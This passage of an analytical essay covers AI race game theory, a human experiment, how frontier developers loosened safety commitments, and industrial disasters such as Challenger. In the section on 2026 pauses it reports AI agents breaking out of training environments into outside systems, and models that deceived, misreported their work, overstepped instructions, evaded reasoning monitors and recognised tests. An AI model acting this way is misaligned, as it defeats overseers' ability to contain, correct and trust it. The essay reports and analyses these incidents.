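Small changes can make care the better choice. If a hasty developer beat a careful one 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, care would be better even at *v* = 0.2, whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not abandon safety in the same way. They thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers already make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause. AI companies seemed to them to have weaker incentives to avoid harm.

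A developer's position in the race also affects how much risk it accepts. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn more about a technology over time and can either use it now or wait until they understand it better. A state waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to its rival. A state that is very hostile and not far behind uses the technology early, because it can still win but probably won't if it waits. In this last case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that close races were the most dangerous when the teams knew each other's capability, but in their model the leading team had to set its safety level once and didn't have the option of waiting to learn more.

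Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, and this can happen in the two-developer game too. Suppose that *v* is 0.6 and both developers are careful because they trust each other. Researchers then find a way to cut the risk of haste from 25 to 20 per cent. Each developer now does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both switch to haste and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Safety research can still reduce the danger, for example by cutting the risk of haste below 5 per cent, but its effect depends on how developers respond to it.

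In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped the assumption that one winner takes the prize. Writing after Amodei and other executives called in September for slowing frontier AI development, they asked whether two firms that care only about profit could do so without a government. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. It earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while safety research can handle both firms' AI, but whenever either firm's AI is too capable for it, there is a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

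Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed, so profits grow by 5 per cent if they pace. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, even firms that decide together would prefer to pace forever only if racing carried the equivalent of more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Firms that decide separately always race when the danger is low. When it is high, they pace because each is too afraid of losing its own profits. In between, they can keep racing or keep pacing, depending on what each expects of the other, much as in the middle range of the two-developer game.

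That is encouraging, because fear can restrain two selfish firms without any law. But Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as a loss of profit, and they note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to society. Firms that don't care about it could find a risk of 3 or 4 per cent a year low enough to race, even if that risk is far too high for everyone else.

For a truce to hold, the firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that a truce is harder to keep if each firm can improve its AI in private for a while, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose once and could not respond to each other. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can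 change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing encourages secrecy. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When these firms cannot watch each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give in.

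Developers also have reasons other than rivalry to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competition as one of three parts of the problem, along with firms' impatience and the danger each firm creates for others. The last two can tempt a company to take shortcuts even if it has no competitors.

### An experiment with human players

People often behave differently from the players in a model. The Anh Han and colleagues developed a version of the race that was simple enough to test with volunteers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose between a safe method, which is slower and costs money, and an unsafe one. The more often a developer chooses the unsafe method, the more likely it is to suffer a setback of its own.

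Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth onward, had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average race had nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied split it.

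A player who won or tied could then have a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. Depending on the group, someone who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance.

In the 90 per cent group, a pair would do much better on average if both players chose Safe than if both chose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68 units but have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, for an average of about 7. People in this group still often chose Unsafe.

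Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often. A person's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

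The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, being ahead, if anything, slightly raised the odds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's haste than that falling behind makes them hasty.

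The researchers had not planned the analyses that found all these patterns, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Because every participant had a rival, we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the extra money that Unsafe paid in every round. Players also endangered only their own winnings, whereas a frontier developer endangers other people. That might make developers more careful than the players were, or less careful, since someone else would bear the loss.

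Fernández Domingos and Han cite older experiments on contests, in which people often took more risks when only the winner gained much or when they had little chance of winning. The results varied with the rules and the participants. None of the participants in these studies ran an AI company, but the finding that competition can increase risk-taking fits the two-developer game, in which even people who don't like gambling have good reason to rush.

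### Careful customers and second places

If customers preferred safe products and could recognise them, a careful company might win more business than it lost by being slow. Askell and colleagues discuss this possibility at length. A company that sells an unsafe product also risks its reputation, lawsuits and new regulation, which should make it more careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up to Han's model, includes a chance that customers find out about a developer's unsafe methods and refuse to use its product, so the developer earns nothing.

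Suppose that in the two-developer game, at *v* = 0.2, a hasty winner has a 20 per cent chance of exposure and that exposure makes its win worthless. Haste against a careful rival is then worth 0.56 instead of 0.69, slightly less than the 0.57 from being careful. Haste would still be the better choice against a hasty rival. Customers could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both companies would be careful if each trusted the other to be.

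Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could do much more than this. Hardly anyone outside a company can judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for accidents to reveal this is a poor method if the harm might be irreversible. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of people who don't use the product. They will probably reward a developer much more for a model that doesn't leak their files or delete their data than for one that is harder to misuse against strangers.

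Another objection is that coming first may matter less than these models assume. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first powerful AI would decide everything, and the two-developer game also has only one winner. But Askell and colleagues point out that being first is sometimes no advantage. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clearer. Anthropic let OpenAI release its chatbot first in 2022, and Anthropic's founders have still become very rich.

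This weakens the case that any company has to cut corners to survive, but the pressure remains. Askell and colleagues describe a "perpetual" race with no finish line, in which companies keep hurrying to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also has no finish line, firms race forever if the danger to their profits is low enough. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement may also think the prize will soon be divided much more unequally, since a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems build their successors. If so, it will behave as if there were only one winner, even if there could be several.

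### When talk of a race creates one

Developers may be wrong about their rivals, and some people have an interest in keeping them wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on that talk of a race could be dangerous even without a real race. For example, in the two-developer game at *v* = 0.7, two developers that trust each other will both be careful. If a lobbyist persuades each that the other is probably cutting corners, both become hasty, which makes the lobbyist's claim true. Talk can also lower *v* directly, by convincing people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe.

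When developers talk about competition, the rival is usually China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, traces how American companies have invoked competition with China. The article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm later paid for a website opposing a Californian safety bill, which it said would let China take the lead. Transformer also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government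 funding to keep up. One official concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

China's published plans give little sign of a national sprint towards AGI. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". An anecdote from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 illustrates the danger. The American government had just published a plan whose first line describes a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made it harder for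 people in China to argue for safety rules.

The same article contains some evidence for the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Government plans also reveal only what a government wants to publish, and a country that is not racing today could start next year.

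Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is strongest against companies that cite China as a reason to escape regulation. It gives much less reason to doubt the rivalry between the American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, so Anthropic had real competitors in mind when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

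## What happened to safety promises when keeping them became costly?

Other developers, like Anthropic, have loosened safety promises once competition made them harder to keep. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and xAI (the former name of SpaceX's AI division) have each dropped, reinterpreted or missed commitments. In 2026, several developers also gave up time and money for safety. What each company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise and what it then did are useful evidence about its leaders' motives.

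### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date. Every group at a frontier developer wants more computing power, and OpenAI could not use this team's share for products and new models.

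The promise was smaller than it sounds because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company started with 100 units and doubled its supply every year, the team's 20 units would be 10 per cent of the total in 2024 and 2.5 per cent in 2026. OpenAI also left unclear whether the team would get that amount every year or in total over four years.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting its share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. He cited about half a dozen unnamed people. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. His statement supports the unnamed sources' account. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

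A few months later, Altman announced that a US government institute would test OpenAI's next model early. By then, according to btw.media, the company was committed to spending 20 per cent of its computing resources on security research. That could be a larger amount, since it no longer depends on what OpenAI owned in 2023. But the commitment is easier to meet, because a company can count much of its ordinary work on product reliability as safety or security research.

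### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's dangerous capabilities "High" if they could make known kinds of severe harm much more likely, and "Critical" if they could make new kinds possible. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release high-risk models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. The old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it seems.

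More importantly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a section on "marginal risk". If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may relax its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

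OpenAI's reason was that its own safeguards could achieve less after a rival's release. That is true, since refusing to help a criminal prevents little if another company's model will help him. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. If that developer's safeguards scored 40 out of 100, the others could lower theirs to 41. OpenAI would also be judging its rival's safeguards and its own effect on the world while it had a product waiting to launch. When it released a Critical model in September 2026, it said its own safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the clause.

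In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if that meant pausing while competitors continued. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with a promise only to *consider* a delay if Anthropic is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe, according to Exame (2026). Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It explained that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told Time that the change was not a U-turn.

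The new condition is least likely to apply in a close race, when a delay would be most useful. Armstrong and colleagues found that close races can be especially dangerous, but no company in a close race has a clear lead, so three evenly matched companies with this policy could all continue development.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a better argument for changing it. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His worry about motivated reasoning is realistic, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had a dangerous capability.

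Anthropic's earlier record under the policy was mixed. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not yet established that the model needed them. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders.

No case is publicly known in which the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company withdrew its promise rather than breaking it. Withdrawing it openly was more honest than ignoring it, but a company that can cancel a promise just before it becomes a burden gives up little by making it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate anything else.

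Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. She says this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them, so Anthropic's detailed promises remained voluntary. OpenAI also has a second framework, for what it calls "specific regulatory obligations".

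### Disputed readings and late reports

Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and accuses several of them of breaking their own rules. It alleges that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 without meeting a requirement of its Preparedness Framework. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, the framework requires safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale internal use, meaning protection against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard.

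OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. They have the better case, because the framework's list of safeguards contains no such condition, although the description of the risk beside it does mention long tasks. If OpenAI could not measure the ability on which its exemption depended, the cautious choice was to assume that the model had it.

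Google promised to evaluate any update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for a new risk evaluation, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. She may be wrong about that, but Google's promise also covered increases in performance, and Deep Think's performance had clearly jumped.

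Google had been late before, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published the safety report about three weeks later. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". It had released GPT-4.1 the day before without a safety report, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies kept their promises under their own definitions, but a report published after a launch can't help outsiders object to that launch.

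xAI has the worst record. The first draft of its safety framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at a summit in Seoul. It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one the following month. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised xAI, said at the time of the release that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

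The August framework did contain an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. It isn't publicly known whether xAI made that model more honest in general or trained it until it passed.

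### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

In 2026 developers also held back models and training runs that they could have continued.

| What the company did | What came before it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut off staff access to a long-running model (July) | New kinds of failure in limited internal use | Before any publicly known harm |
| OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (July and August) | Its models broke into Hugging Face | After an incident |
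| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (August) | Its models entered three organisations' systems during tests | After incidents |
| OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills (September) | It rated the model Critical | Before any publicly known harm from the model |
| Meta delayed a Muse model (announced in September) | Concerns about safety and security | Before any publicly known harm |
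| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (September) | An agent in training got onto the internet | After an incident |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | Before release |

Anthropic described its pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta's delay is known mainly from Mark Zuckerberg. ETV Bharat reported that he mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. OpenAI published much more about its decisions, so outsiders can examine them more closely.

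OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's usual tests had missed the long-running model's failures, and that it used those failures to design new tests. OpenAI announced this on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that OpenAI paused training after that attack.

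The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring, which has continued since the pause ended, now uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

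But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra slowed work on that model without much reducing the company's overall training. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that over the next week, the number of processors assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent. As researchers moved to other models, the number assigned to those rose by 17.2 per cent, making up about 85 per cent of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

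OpenAI's own rules arguably required more. Its framework tells it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and in 2025 it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI presented its early August notice about Astra as an application of the framework. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and some work on Astra had continued under stricter security. OpenAI could answer that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical. It made that judgement on 1 September in its post *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also declared the safeguards sufficient.

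OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. It admitted that the limits would block some legitimate work by customers trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In August, the month before the pause, OpenAI had said that after a top-priority alert, staff should stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September its monitors took 15 minutes to flag the agent that had got online, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Unless OpenAI had given the alert a lower priority, it missed its own target. It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

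ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and cut off internet access during frontier training until it has better safeguards. These changes made training safer than just waiting 11 days would have.

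### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also described a trade-off in which training a model to persist with difficult tasks can make it more likely to overstep.

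This is the best example of restraint in the table, since OpenAI gave up a finished product before it had hurt any customer. OpenAI's motive is still unclear, because it also had commercial reasons to hold the product back. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another scandal that autumn would have hurt the company.

On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving the earlier model, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The delay may have done OpenAI little harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

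*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The report compares GPT-6.2 with September's GPT-6 Astra rather than with GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or decided to tolerate some of it. In some tests GPT-6.2 was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. OpenAI disclosed all this and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High for the ability to speed up AI research.

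### Would different leaders have acted differently?

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently under the same competitive pressure, so competition alone did not determine what they did. Both were preparing to sell shares, and both had disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called it a positive sign.

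Their positions differed, however. OpenAI's models had broken out of a contained environment, while Anthropic's had used internet access they had been given by accident. OpenAI also had a model that might be Critical. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused, which suggests that pressure can also come from staff. By the end of the month, Anthropic had reported pauses of its own, so the companies' actions differed less than their initial statements.

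Comparing each company with itself strengthens the case that circumstances drove these decisions. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it held back a chatbot in 2022 and when it gave up its pledge in 2026. Altman ran OpenAI both when it wrote the clause about rivals and when it shelved GPT-6.1. A fixed trait such as greed or conscience can't explain both decisions at either company. By 2026, Anthropic had far more to lose by stopping than it did in 2022. The attack on Hugging Face and the attention that followed gave OpenAI more to lose if it didn't stop.

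Leaders seem to affect how much a company promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted the commitments of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, contained conditions for halting development. xAI's policy had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about extinction for longer than almost any other executive, so his public beliefs were a poor guide to his company's rules. xAI was also trying to catch up with larger rivals, which may explain part of the difference.

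None of these cases shows what a leader would do if caution threatened the company's place at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic paused for days or weeks and kept developing other models in the meantime. Anthropic withdrew its original pledge, which could have required a pause with no fixed end.

A leader who accepted such a pause might not stay in charge for long. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The dispute showed how hard it is for a board to overrule employees and investors together, though it was not about a pause. Anthropic has tried to protect itself with an independent trust, which can elect most of its board even now that the company has public shareholders. The trust already existed when Anthropic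 gave up its pledge in February.

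## How did pride, competition and routine lead to disasters in other industries?

Investigators have traced disasters in older industries from the first design decision to the last ignored warning, but no official inquiry has yet done this for an AI accident. Routine was the main cause of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Competition contributed heavily to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and one man's faith in his own judgement led to the loss of the Titan submersible in 2023. Each disaster also had other causes. In all three, somebody saw danger in time and objected.

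### Challenger's damaged seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster consisted of steel segments filled with solid fuel, and two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. A Utah company, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

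The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, traces the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work once the pressure rose, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Many of them still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

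Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, NASA and Thiokol found reasons to keep flying:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into one ring | They did not discuss it at the safety review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | They calculated that damage could not exceed 2.3 mm, and accepted it because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a laboratory |
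| January 1985 | Gas had got past the first ring in a joint between segments | Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint near the nozzle, the first ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and gas had damaged the second | Marshall put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights |

The April damage was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak test, saying its pressure had been too low to reveal that the first ring wasn't sealing, and they raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the other joints too.

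The stronger leak test probably made the damage more common. Technicians blew air into each joint, and the air could leave holes in the putty that protected the rings from heat. As they raised the pressure in the nozzle joint in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Engineers at both organisations knew that the test could make holes, but wanted to be sure that the first ring sealed.

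### The night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but its members complained that they could not get help from the rest of the company.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a very cold night in Florida. This worried Thiokol's engineers because gas had leaked past the first ring during the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the joint temperature was 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference with Marshall, they recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm. Mulloy challenged their evidence. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

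Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and another engineer argued again for delay, until a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol changed its advice and recommended launching. Nobody told the officials who gave final permission about the argument.

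Thiokol had good evidence that cold made the rings slower to spring back. In a 1985 test, its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints on Challenger were at about 31°F (−1°C).

The flight record also contained a warning, but the managers missed it because they looked only at flights with damage. Those flights had taken place on both warm and cold days, so temperature did not seem to matter. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with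 damage would be only about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, but the pattern was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

### How a warning becomes normal

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". He said that each time the shuttle came back safely with damaged rings, people concluded they could lower their standards a little.

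The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, which allowed them to grant waivers after engineers had analysed a problem and recommended flying. The managers did not think they were gambling, because they believed that calculations and tests proved the booster rockets' O-rings would hold. Even on the night before the launch, when the NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy demanded numbers rather than the engineers' judgement, he was applying NASA's normal standard of proof. The engineers, who feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing, could not easily meet that standard, partly because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

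Vaughan's term for what had happened is "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a warning sign or broken rule as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. At NASA it worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers set a standard, which was that no hot gas should reach the rings.
2. A flight violated the standard, but the shuttle landed safely.
3. Engineers studied the damage and found a reason to think that it would stay within a limit.
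4. Managers accepted the limit as the new standard, so damage within it no longer caused alarm.
5. A later flight exceeded the limit, and the process began again from a worse starting point.

People compare each flight with recent ones instead of with the original design, so every change looks small. Nobody has to lie or choose a large risk at any of these steps. Information also gets lost as it moves up to senior managers. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall wrote an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature. The version that reached NASA's top review was one page long and left temperature out.

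Safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 29 per cent (0.95²⁴). Twenty-four successes therefore could not rule out a risk that nobody would have knowingly accepted. An AI developer would be in a similar position if an agent repeatedly tried to get out of its test environment and never did any harm. The developer's engineers could learn from each attempt, or they could start to see the attempts as normal.

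In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, against the design rules. The board also found that NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had once treated damage to the O-rings.

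### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aeroplane to replace its 737. But in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would be much quicker and cheaper.

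The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, so in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. The aeroplane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and push it down again each time the pilots pulled it up.

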